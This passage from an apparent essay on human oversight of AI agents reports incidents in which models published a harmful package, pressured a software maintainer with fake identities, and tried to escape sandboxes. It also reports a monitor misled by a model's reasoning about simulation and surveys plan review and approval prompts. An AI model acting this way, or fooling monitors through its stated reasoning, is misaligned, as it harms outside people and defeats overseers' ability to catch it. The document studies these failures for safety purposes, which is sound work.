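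The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized it was dealing with a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It had noted in its written reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it realized its target was real. That may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from other points.

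Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person would have had plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

A human supervisor's judgment would have depended on what they read. Anthropic later ran an automated monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. With the model's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A person might be harder to persuade, but the result is a reason to look at an agent's actions before its explanations.

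In a separate British test, human review worked. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing data and contained the incident within about an hour, but the institute had no system designed to monitor the runs live. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also criticizes the lack of live monitoring in the year's other test incidents.

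These incidents also suggest limits to what testing can catch. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe, and they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The company has added such a test and expects that other gaps remain. It also changed its diagnosis after describing the incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September it called the behavior misaligned because the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, though it did not find that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

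### Whether better models will make supervision unnecessary

Most of these incidents involved models that have since been replaced, and their successors may not make the same mistakes. If errors keep falling, people could drop supervision once agents are good enough.

Anthropic's tests provide evidence for this view. It built a simulated version of its test incidents and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In another set of tasks, a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of a closed-off environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

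However, the improvement doesn't follow capability very closely. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs in the first simulation, far less often than the more capable Mythos 5. Every model AISI analyzed in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, but AISI found no clear trend between capability and how often they tried. AISI suggests that the specifics of training, including training for good behavior, matter a great deal.

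Anthropic reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained the second without those tasks and also penalized it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Better models may well need less supervision, but companies have to choose to train them to respect boundaries, which sometimes makes them less convenient to use.

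Mitchell and colleagues point out that the objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that training on human ratings can replace supervision, because tired or overly trusting people may reward fluent, confident answers. This second argument is plausible, but the cycle they describe, in which poor supervision trains models that are harder to supervise, is a hypothesis.

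The objection is strongest against checking everything. If each check takes two minutes and an agent gets one task in ten wrong, a person who checks every task spends an average of 20 minutes per error the agent makes. If the agent gets one in a thousand wrong, that rises to more than 33 hours. At that rate, checking every museum booking would be a waste of time, though checking every deletion of a live database might not be. People will probably intervene less often as agents improve, and much of the time that will be the right decision.

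Some questions remain even if the agent carries out its instructions perfectly, because instructions are often ambiguous. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user of a shared computing system wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running program with the closest name, even though it could have belonged to someone else. A more capable model will guess correctly more often, particularly if it can consult the user's messages and calendar. But when only the user knows the answer, the best it can do is ask, which brings the user back into the task.

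Approval can be just as ambiguous. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a second model to decide whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic examined some of the dangerous actions this model wrongly allowed. In most of them, the model had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't establish that the agent may overwrite the change's history.

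People also change their minds while an agent is working. A friend drops out of the museum visit, or the buyer sees the prices and decides that Sunday would do after all. An agent that followed the original request perfectly would then buy the wrong tickets. Incident records contain little about such changes, so this argument rests mostly on everyday experience. In a related case recounted by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning saved material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had withdrawn permission by making them private. A better model helps in these cases only if it is informed of the change.

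Of these matters, authority over other people is the hardest to settle by making agents more capable. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to restore the person's place, it could not. Greater skill might have prevented the accident, but if the user had told the agent to remove the other member, a perfectly obedient agent would have done the same harm on purpose. The user would have had no right to give that instruction, and the person who lost the place had no contact with the agent.

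Organizations already restrict capable people for this reason. A rule that two engineers must approve a change to a live system applies even to the company's best engineer, because it is meant to keep any one person from deciding alone. An agent that works under an engineer's account can make the change without either engineer's approval, even if its code is flawless.

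## Who is in whose loop: the case for "AI-in-the-loop"

The term "human-in-the-loop" doesn't specify who has authority over a decision, as a rule that two engineers must approve a change does. It covers both an engineer who makes every decision with an agent's help and one who clicks "allow" while the agent makes them. Technology leaders often promise to keep humans in the loop, but Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found no settled answer to who these humans are, what the loop is or where people fit into it.

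Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, because a person runs the process and the AI supports them.

### A video recommender and a physician's assistant

They begin with two systems that look alike. The first recommends videos. A person can correct it when it shows something inappropriate, or mislead it on purpose. Either way, the recommender weighs the feedback and selects the next video.

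The second assists a physician who has prescribed oral steroids for pain from a diabetic patient's knee injury. The AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may reply that relieving the acute pain matters more. If she didn't know about the diabetes, she changes the prescription.

Both systems take an expert's input and return a suggestion. But the recommender chooses the video, while the physician chooses the drug and would go on treating patients if the clinic switched off its AI.

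The argument built on these examples has four steps:

1. In many systems described as human-in-the-loop, a person makes the decisions and could make them without the AI.
2. Such systems differ from AI-run ones in who has control, where bias comes in and what counts as good performance.
3. A designer who confuses the two will look for the wrong errors and run the wrong tests.
4. Systems run by people therefore need their own name and their own form of evaluation.

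Natarajan and colleagues support the first step of their argument with examples, not a count of mislabeled published systems, so "many" is their impression of the field.

The second step is better supported. When the AI decides, bias comes from its training data and from the people who advise it, so the system may need to estimate how much to trust each of them. When a person decides, the data can still be biased, and the person can also misread the output or believe it only when it confirms an existing opinion. For example, a physician who is sure about steroids may dismiss a correct warning.

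The tests differ for the same reason. Developers can score a recommender on accuracy, but the assistant's developers need to know whether patients do better, because an accurate warning that physicians ignore does nothing for patients. Natarajan and colleagues consider it essential here to run ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes.

Their paper also classifies 12 tasks from six fields. The two from finance show how fine the distinction can be:

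| Task | Classification | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Automate (human-in-the-loop) | AI flags suspicious transactions, and people confirm them |
| Investment advice | Collaborate (AI-in-the-loop) | A human adviser chooses the strategy, using the AI's analyses and recommendations |

A person makes the final decision in both rows, so final authority doesn't distinguish them. In fraud detection, the AI selects the cases that people see, and a fraud it misses may never reach anyone. The investment adviser starts from a client's needs and can ignore the AI entirely. A system in which a person only confirms what the AI has selected is therefore human-in-the-loop, even if that person can reject any selection.

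The classification also depends on how much of the work one looks at. Natarajan and colleagues describe the two arrangements as nested. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined task that suits automation, but it is part of a diagnosis that a physician should direct.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reversed the phrase "human-in-the-loop" before Natarajan and colleagues did. It proposed an "algorithm-in-the-loop" framework for courts where judges see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Green and Chen cared about the score's accuracy only indirectly, because their main concern was whether the score makes judges more accurate and fair. Their summary paper, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), draws almost the same contrast as Natarajan and colleagues, who cite neither work.

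Also in 2019, Lubars and Tan's *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* used "machine-in-the-loop" for designs in which the person leads and the machine assists. Lubars and Tan asked American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, how much AI help they would want with one of 100 tasks. The four options were no help (1), "the human leads and the AI assists" (2), "the AI leads and the human assists" (3) and full automation (4).

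The second option was the most popular. When Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each task, no task reached 3.5, their threshold for an overall preference for full automation.

That finding is weaker than it sounds. Most tasks had only five responses, so an average of 3.5 required at least three of the five people to choose full automation. Respondents also agreed very little about individual tasks. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement was 0.06 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. The survey suggests that people generally want to stay in charge, but designers can't use it to determine what people want for a particular task. It also predates ChatGPT by three years.

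Workers' preferences were nearer the middle in a newer survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which used a five-level scale of human involvement. The third level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of 104 occupations.

"AI in the loop" was the theme of a November 2022 conference at HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The event page, *2022 HAI Fall Conference on AI in the Loop* (2022), states that "Humans are in charge" and that the AI belongs in the loop. In the announcement, *AI in the Loop* (2022), HAI's associate director, Russ Altman, argued that human control should be the default and autonomous systems a rare exception.

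This position concerned how to build AI and included no test for telling one kind of system from the other. Altman expected the speakers to disagree on whether engineers could turn "human-centered" into clear design principles.

The idea has since reached people who build and use such systems. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes software for planning offices that was designed as AI-in-the-loop because planning decisions have legal consequences and a professional must answer for them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the software developer Jon Udell's complaint that "human in the loop" hands authority to machines. Udell would rather developers keep their own way of working and invite agents into it.

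### Three agents and one report

The distinction is harder to apply to agents because they act, whereas the physician's assistant gives advice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows one request through several designs. A user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. If the user is an economist who has to brief the members of a trade association, we can ask who sets the goal, who decides, and whether the process would exist without the AI.

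With one agent, the economist approves every step. The agent proposes opening an article, downloading a dataset or running some code, then waits for her answer. She formally decides everything, but in practice she accepts or rejects steps that the agent has chosen. If she often refuses and redirects it, she is running the research with an assistant. If she allows 200 steps in a row, she is closer to the person confirming fraud alerts. The software is the same in both cases, so nobody can classify the arrangement from the product's settings alone.

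A second agent submits a plan to the economist. She deletes a survey she considers unreliable, adds a government source and approves the rest. She has decided on the method, but the agent then chooses which figures to copy and how to combine them, largely without her. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single tool call.

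The last agent works overnight, makes all the decisions about sources and methods, and leaves a finished report. If the economist treats the report as one source among several and writes her own briefing, the AI still supports a process that belongs to her. But if the agent emails the report to the members at 4 a.m., it has made the most important decision. What the agent can do before she sees its work matters more here than the number of approvals.

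*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) offers a way to describe such mixtures by separating who initiates a task, who oversees its execution and who has final authority. When the overnight report stays on her computer, the economist initiates the work and has final authority over its use, but nobody oversees the execution.

The other two questions don't separate these cases, because the economist sets the goal each time and would have to brief the members even without an agent. Both questions become useful when an organization changes the job itself. If the association starts producing a briefing for each of 400 industries every night, no one could do the work by hand, so the process exists only because of the AI. If a scheduled program starts each run, nobody sets that day's goal.

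### From operator to observer

"AI-in-the-loop" and "human-in-the-loop" are too coarse to describe all these arrangements, and researchers have long used scales instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Regulators and carmakers use the same approach in the levels of driving automation.

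Scales for AI agents differ in whose role they describe. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a scale by Morris and colleagues describes the AI's role, while one by Feng and colleagues describes the user's. The two scales share some terms, which can cause confusion. In Morris's scale, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, but in Feng's it is a person whom the agent consults while leading the work.

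Feng and colleagues define five levels and apply them to the request about generative AI:

| User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes on request | The whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
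| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views on the plan and sources | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent follows its own plan and asks only for logins, help when stuck and consent to important actions | The user can answer requests and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the report alone | The user can read the log and shut the agent down |

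AI-in-the-loop fits the operator and, depending on how the person and the AI divide the work, the collaborator. Human-in-the-loop, as Natarajan and colleagues use the term, fits the consultant and the approver. The observer has less power than a person on the loop usually has, because the observer can only step in by stopping everything.

An agent that asks before every step is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. They count it as having low autonomy because it can do nothing alone, but its user spends the day approving requests, which is the role they describe at level 4. An agent can therefore ask its user more often while leaving them less of the thinking.

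Mitchell and colleagues criticize such scales more broadly for leaving out how hard each role is. An approver has fewer duties than an operator but, to approve well, must judge each action as an expert would, foresee side effects, and remember what the agent has already done and why. This can demand more concentration than operating, and less practice at the task can also erode the skill needed for it.

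### Why foundation models pull the other way

Natarajan and colleagues raise a difficulty for their proposal. They write that current foundation models fit more easily into the human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the AI is the primary actor and people monitor or improve the results. Because these models can do many tasks with little extra training, people can limit themselves to giving feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. The models are likely to remain reactive rather than become real collaborators unless they understand the user's goals, beliefs and uncertainties.

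They had text generators in mind, and agents make the problem larger. Cheng and Cheng (2026) apply the distinction to agents in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. They argue that systems often begin as AI-in-the-loop and that authority shifts toward the agent as it gains the ability to act. People then step in only for exceptions and risky cases.

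This account fits the products surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which classified 30 widely used agents by the five user roles. Chat assistants that wait for the next message were at levels 1 to 3. The five browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, and two of them gave users no way to take part once a task had begun.

On business platforms, the level changed between setup and use. An employee might design an agent with AI help at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email. The employee had then made all their decisions before anyone knew what the email would contain.

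The index covers products as of the end of 2025, and companies have changed them since. It relies on public documents and demonstrations, without systematic tests of how the agents behave. It is still a better guide than the term a company uses, and it suggests that few browser agents would qualify as AI-in-the-loop while running.

None of this makes the shift inevitable. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A developer can take a model that could write the whole report and build a tool that only suggests searches. The difficulty does show that AI-in-the-loop takes deliberate work, because a general-purpose agent will do the planning unless someone designs it not to.

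### What a new name can't do

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) distinguishes between the person who introduces an algorithm to serve an organization's goals and the person who must make final decisions with it. The second may be a caseworker whose manager expects the algorithm to save time. Calling the caseworker the decision-maker doesn't give them the authority to reject the algorithm's advice or the time to think about it, nor does it protect them if they disagree with the algorithm too often.

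Authority over the decision isn't enough either, as Green and Chen found. They showed 554 people on Mechanical Turk short profiles of criminal defendants and asked them to estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released. One group also saw a computer's risk score, which they could use or ignore. This was AI-in-the-loop, since the participants made every prediction and earned more for accurate ones. Yet the group that saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score itself. The more confident participants also tended to perform worse.

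When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it also moved their predictions 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants weren't judges, so the figures may not apply to courts.

Real officials may lean the other way. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consider risk scores. The scores recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. These judges clearly kept control of their decisions, but the release rates can't establish whether they used it well.

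The new name could also do harm by implying that people exercise judgment in systems where they only click. Cheng and Cheng define AI-in-the-loop partly by the person's final decision authority, and a company could claim that people have this authority over any agent with an approval button. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for approvers, and experiments on approval prompts give reasons to take it seriously.

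The name can also affect who is held responsible. If the person officially makes the decisions, they are officially to blame, even for a mistake buried in the 150th step. Google already holds users responsible for what its browser agent buys.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that an agent can safely take them without approval. But a log records only that someone clicked "allow". If people clicked out of habit, the company would be giving the agent more authority based on approvals nobody had thought about.

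### Measuring the person and the AI together

The best reply to these objections is to concede most of them and defend the name "AI-in-the-loop" as a way of changing what developers measure, without claiming that it improves supervision.

Suppose two agents each order museum tickets for 100 users. Agent A gets 90 orders right on its own, and its mistakes are easy to see. Users fix eight of the ten wrong orders and spoil one correct order, leaving 97 correct. Agent B gets 94 right on its own, but its mistakes look plausible. Users fix two of the six wrong orders and also spoil one correct order, leaving 95 correct. B would score higher if the agents were tested alone, but users end up with more correct orders with A.

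These numbers are invented, but the same kind of reversal occurs in experiments. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates four programming tasks each, two with a coding agent and two without. The participants solved 18.9% of their tasks alone and 31.1% with the agent. The agent alone solved 0.67% of a matching set, so it would have looked nearly useless on a conventional test.

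The result shows why it matters to measure people and agents together, but not how good agents are. Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to need both a person and an agent, and rejected any that mid-2025 models could usually solve. They expect that agents will be able to solve some of the tasks alone as models improve.

*UpBench* and *CentaurEval* draw on a proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI as a team. *UpBench* (2025) describes it as a shift away from testing pure automation. For supervision, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the task recovers. However the system is labelled, an approval button that people click without reading would do badly on error detection.

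Feng and colleagues propose a related test called assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives more help each round, starting with approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. This measures the least help the agent needs, but not whether the person would have done better work without the agent, which is the comparison that matters when the process belongs to the person.

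Measuring people and AI together is slower and more expensive because it requires people, and the results depend on who takes part. They can also be evidence against keeping a person involved. Afroogh and colleagues summarize a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, a moderate loss.

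Most of today's agents are newer than those experiments, but the pattern is a problem for AI-in-the-loop. As models overtake people at a task, the evaluation that supporters of AI-in-the-loop ask for will more often favor leaving the person out. Altman's case for human control as the default would then need reasons other than accuracy. For the economist, one such reason is that the association's members can question her about the briefing and hold her responsible for it.

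## Reviewing the plan before work starts

Several coding agents now have a "plan mode" that lets the person responsible for an agent's work correct its plan before there is anything to undo. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that the company added the mode to Claude Code partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. Reviewing a plan shifts their attention from single steps to the overall strategy, where Anthropic finds that users most want to use their judgment.

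### From a request to an approved plan

In Claude Code, plan review has four steps:

1. The agent explores the project by reading files and running commands. The harness normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, though not if the user has made it possible to skip all permission checks.
2. The agent writes a plan and presents it.
3. The user approves the plan or tells the agent what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.
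4. After approval, the agent leaves plan mode and starts editing.

Plans vary in how detailed they are. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose plans have seven sections: the goal, the context, files to change, files to create, steps, ways to verify the result, and risks. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan mode for Microsoft Excel with shorter plans, limited to seven one-sentence steps to keep them easy to read and edit.

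Some agents ask questions before they write anything. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a tool that lets Google's coding agent pause its research and ask about the user's goals instead of guessing.

Products also differ in how firmly they prevent changes during planning. xAI's help page *Plan Mode* warns that the mode blocks its coding agent's editing tools but not the command line, through which the agent can still write to files. Kumar and colleagues found that an agent with instructions for both planning and execution sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning, so they moved planning to a separate agent without editing tools.

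Approving a plan can also change the permissions for the work that follows. In Claude Code, one approval option has the user approve each edit, while another switches the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who chooses auto mode therefore gives up many later chances to be consulted.

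### Magentic-UI and AgentClick

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research agent behind the museum-ticket example, is open-source software for studying how people and agents work together. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, directs several specialized agents (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer handles documents. The software represents the user as another team member, UserProxy, so the Orchestrator can assign a step to a person. It is instructed to try the other agents first and to ask the user for clarification or when the team gets stuck.

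If a request seems unclear, the Orchestrator asks about it. Then it writes a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible. For the museum visit, a plan might look like this:

| Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find tickets | Open the science museum's own website and find adult tickets for this Saturday, up to $60 each |
| WebSurfer | Fill in the order | Select two tickets and go to the payment page |
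| UserProxy | Pay | Ask the user to enter the card details |

The buyer had said "no more than $60" and meant the total, but the agent took it as the limit for each ticket. The buyer can see the misunderstanding in the plan before the agent spends any money. They can change "each" to "in total" in the plan itself, or type a message and let the Orchestrator revise the step. The Orchestrator shows each new version until the buyer accepts one.

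During execution, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, it writes a new one and asks for approval again. Afterward, the user can have a model turn the record of the run into a saved plan, edit it, and attach it to a later request. This saves a regular museum visitor some effort, but a saved plan can apply an old price limit to a new purchase.

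Mozannar and colleagues expected planning together to resolve ambiguity, bring in the user's knowledge, and draw on people's planning skills where these are better than the agent's. They also expected that users who had seen the plan could watch the execution less closely, which is safe only if the agent follows the plan.

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. They often edited plans to add preferences. Four said that the system followed its plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. One participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was still unfamiliar. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

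*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) adds a similar editor to existing agents that run in a terminal, a text-only window. The agent sends its plan to a page in the user's browser, which shows each step as a card labeled by type, such as a file operation or a command. The user can rewrite, reorder or delete the cards. In one demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked the user to choose a software framework before showing any later steps. In AgentClick, the user saw all the steps and added two conditions, one of which was to save a copy of the model after every ten rounds of training. The agent then carried out the revised plan.

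This shows that the editor works, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test in a controlled study whether people find more mistakes with it. AgentClick also relies on written instructions to make the agent submit its work for review, which is a weaker barrier than Claude Code's block on edits.

### Whether people recognize a bad plan

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but 3% of its requests to approve a single action. The 39% figure doesn't measure how many rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved. A user who likes a plan but wants one more test added may well count as rejecting it. Many of these users also chose plan mode themselves, so they may have been more willing than most to read the plans.

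To measure whether people can tell good plans from bad ones, researchers need to know which plans are good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two could edit the plan, and two had to accept it as written. Within each pair, one group could correct the agent's individual actions, while the other had to let it run.

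Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed about 50% of the time in all four groups. A person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%, and many participants came close to trusting every plan. In both groups that could not edit the plan, at least 79% of participants trusted each flawed plan.

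Editing had mixed effects on the work itself. The ranges below cover the groups with and without control over individual actions, and quality is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Plan quality, no editing | Plan quality, editing | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
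| All six tasks | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 53–54% | 47–56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A few participants split the step so the agent could complete the task. Others damaged correct plans, and all three of these got worse on average. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Editing also made the task more mentally demanding and frustrating. One participant reported mostly leaving the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

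The experiment is good evidence that an edit button doesn't by itself make people better judges of a plan. It is weaker evidence about whether people notice that an agent has misunderstood them, because He and colleagues assigned the tasks, so participants had no wishes of their own to compare with the plan. The flaw in the currency plan was also a quirk of a format that participants had just learned in a tutorial, and the model is much less capable than current ones.

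Review can damage correct plans, which suggests skipping it for simple tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software engineers, recommends beginning sessions with a plan. xAI, by contrast, advises against starting with one for obvious fixes, renaming and other changes with only one sensible approach.

### Revising the plan during the work

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment could not return to the plan once execution had started, even if they then noticed a mistake in it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for academic researchers that allows this. The system puts the plan inside the researcher's own project document and lets the researcher assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run one step, correct its output, and rewrite the remaining steps based on the result. For instance, a researcher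 can remove irrelevant papers from the search results before the agent summarizes the rest.

Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same agent, on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. They spent 34% of the session passively inspecting results in Cocoa, compared with 54% in the chat window.

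Seven of the lab participants then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, particularly strategic decisions and close reading. Letting people take over parts of a plan may therefore be more useful once they know what the agent does well.

None of this measures whether Cocoa's users caught errors. The chat window used for comparison had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of revising a plan during the work from the benefit of having an editable plan at all.

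Kumar and colleagues had 24 participants build spreadsheets with and without plan mode, using the same model. With plan mode, participants answered more questions at the start, asked for fewer refinements later and liked the tool better, but the researchers found no notable difference between the final workbooks. For open-ended office work, plan review may mainly let people explain what they want earlier, at a stage when doing so is more pleasant.

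### When the work departs from the plan

A reviewer can approve a sound plan and still get the wrong result. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent had a fully correct plan in 717 cases and failed in 235 of them, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. Newer models will fail less often, but they will still have to fill in details that the plan leaves open.

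*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined how closely a coding agent follows its instructions, using 21,120 runs with four models and eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agent fix more software problems. Repeating the plan at intervals reduced departures from it and could improve the results further. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none, so approving a plan without careful review can hurt the results even when the agent would have done well without one.

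Developers don't always allow for such departures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. They judged the finished code by how good the plan looked, because reading a plan takes much less effort than reading code. Reading the plan is a reasonable way to learn what the agent intended, but using it to judge the code assumes that the agent followed the plan, which is what the developer needs to check.

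A plan can also leave out a decision that nobody realized was open. If the museum plan had said only "select two tickets within budget", the buyer would have approved it, and the agent could still have spent $120. Anthropic trains Claude to pause when it meets a gap that only the user can fill, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Auto mode discourages such pauses by nudging Claude to keep going.

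### Stating assumptions and asking again

One remedy is to have the agent write its assumptions into the plan. In the Excel prototype, users can ignore questions that don't interest them, and the agent doesn't ask again. If it needs an answer, it makes an assumption and includes it in the plan, where the user can change it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tests short questions meant to make users think before they judge an AI's plan and the draft text based on it. Of the 214 participants, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered "what if" questions about changing a key step, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting AI output that is wrong) the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both seemed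 to offer no advantage and may have been counterproductive. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, though, so designers who rely on user ratings could pick the less effective version. All the tasks involved writing, so the results may not apply to plans for purchases or code.

Some developers use a second model to look for assumptions in a plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer had Claude write a plan and OpenAI's Codex criticize it until the two agreed. Another made the agent refer back to the plan at every step. The paper reports these habits as developers described them and doesn't establish how many errors they prevent.

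*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) builds similar checks into the agent's routine. The agent looks for ambiguities before it executes a plan. It must ask about any unresolved choice with real consequences before doing work that depends on the answer. Before reporting back, it must also review any tool failures and material adjustments it made, then correct the work, ask the user, or qualify its conclusion.

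Users would soon tire of approving every change to a plan. Three of Magentic-UI's twelve testers found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. A better rule might be to ask again only when the agent initiates the change and the change affects something the user cares about, such as the seller, the date or the price.

Such a rule would help if Saturday sold out and the agent proposed Sunday instead, because the buyer would see the revised plan and could refuse it. But it would not help if the agent meant to select Saturday and clicked on Sunday by mistake. The plan would still list Saturday, so the agent would have no reason to request another review. Even a buyer who had read and corrected every line of the plan would need to catch the wrong date on the payment page.

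## Approval prompts and what people catch with them

When an agent reaches the payment page, an approval prompt is the buyer's last chance to catch a wrong date before the charge goes through. The buyer can still miss the error because the prompt doesn't show the date clearly, or because they have answered 40 prompts that day and no longer read them.

### What a prompt contains

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) breaks the design of approval prompts into six choices: what the user approves, how much work one approval covers, what triggers the request, which answers the user can give, how much information the user sees, and what the product does to limit fatigue.

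In Codex, for example, a typical trigger for an approval prompt is an action outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves clicks but also covers later actions the user hasn't seen.

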